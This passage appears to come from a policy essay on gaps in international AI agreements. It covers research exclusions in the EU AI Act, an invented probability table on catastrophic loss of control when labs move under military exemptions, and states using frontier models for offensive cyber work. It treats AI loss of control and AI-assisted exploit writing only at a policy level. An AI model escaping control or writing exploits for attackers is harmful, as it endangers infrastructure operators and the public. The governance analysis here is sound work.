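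Existing agreements leave gaps in their coverage of frontier risks, more because of their research exclusions than their defence exclusions. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test counts as "real-world" if the developer tried to isolate it and failed, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Council of Europe convention has a similar exclusion, but it makes an exception for risky tests, which would probably bring the Hugging Face test under the convention. Negotiators could narrow both research exclusions without discussing military projects.

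A civilian mandate cannot reach a ministry's own training run, and a single failure there might be enough for a catastrophe. How much this matters depends on how many projects move under the exemption and how dangerous they become. Suppose nine companies and one military laboratory each have a 2% chance per year of a disastrous loss of control, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18.3%. A civilian rule then halves the risk at each company that remains covered:

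| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| No rule | 18.3% |
| All nine companies follow the rule | 10.5% |
| Two company projects move under the exemption, at 2% risk each | 12.3% |
| Two projects move, and secrecy raises their risk to 5% each | 17.6% |
| Three projects move, at 5% risk each | 20.9% |

The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they suggest that the critics are wrong to treat an exempt laboratory as fatal in itself, because the rule still removes a large part of the total risk. The danger is that the rule drives projects into places with less scrutiny. In this example, three such moves out of nine are enough to leave the world worse off than with no rule.

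Negotiators should therefore worry about rules that companies have a strong reason to escape. A duty to report accidents and isolate tests is probably a small enough burden that few developers would give up their commercial market to avoid it, but more might do so to avoid a strict limit on training.

### A state's offensive cyber programme

A government may use a frontier model to find unknown flaws in foreign software and write code that exploits them. The argument that civilian talks must fail is largely correct for this use. The government can exempt it as military or intelligence work, and its secrecy makes inspection very difficult. States also have no shared interest in ending such programmes, because each hopes to benefit from its own.

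A civilian mandate can still weaken the programme indirectly. The US executive order tells the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that will coordinate with industry and critical infrastructure operators to find and repair flaws. Governments could link such bodies across borders. Once a hospital or power company repairs a flaw, a foreign cyber unit can no longer use it, whatever the unit's legal status. But a participating government might keep some flaws secret for its own attacks, and a civilian forum would have no way to find out.

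Rules for developers would also have some effect, since they could require a company to protect a model that is good at hacking and to verify who gets access to it. But they could not easily stop the company from supplying its own government with a version with fewer safeguards, especially if it could lose all its defence contracts by refusing.

The separate military talks could cover part of what the civilian negotiations leave out. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* refers to "systems that support military operations" as well as weapons, so it should cover a model used by an army's cyber command. If a civilian intelligence agency used the same model, the military talks would probably exclude it as civilian AI. The UN's scientific panel could then examine it, although the panel's first report left such operations out.
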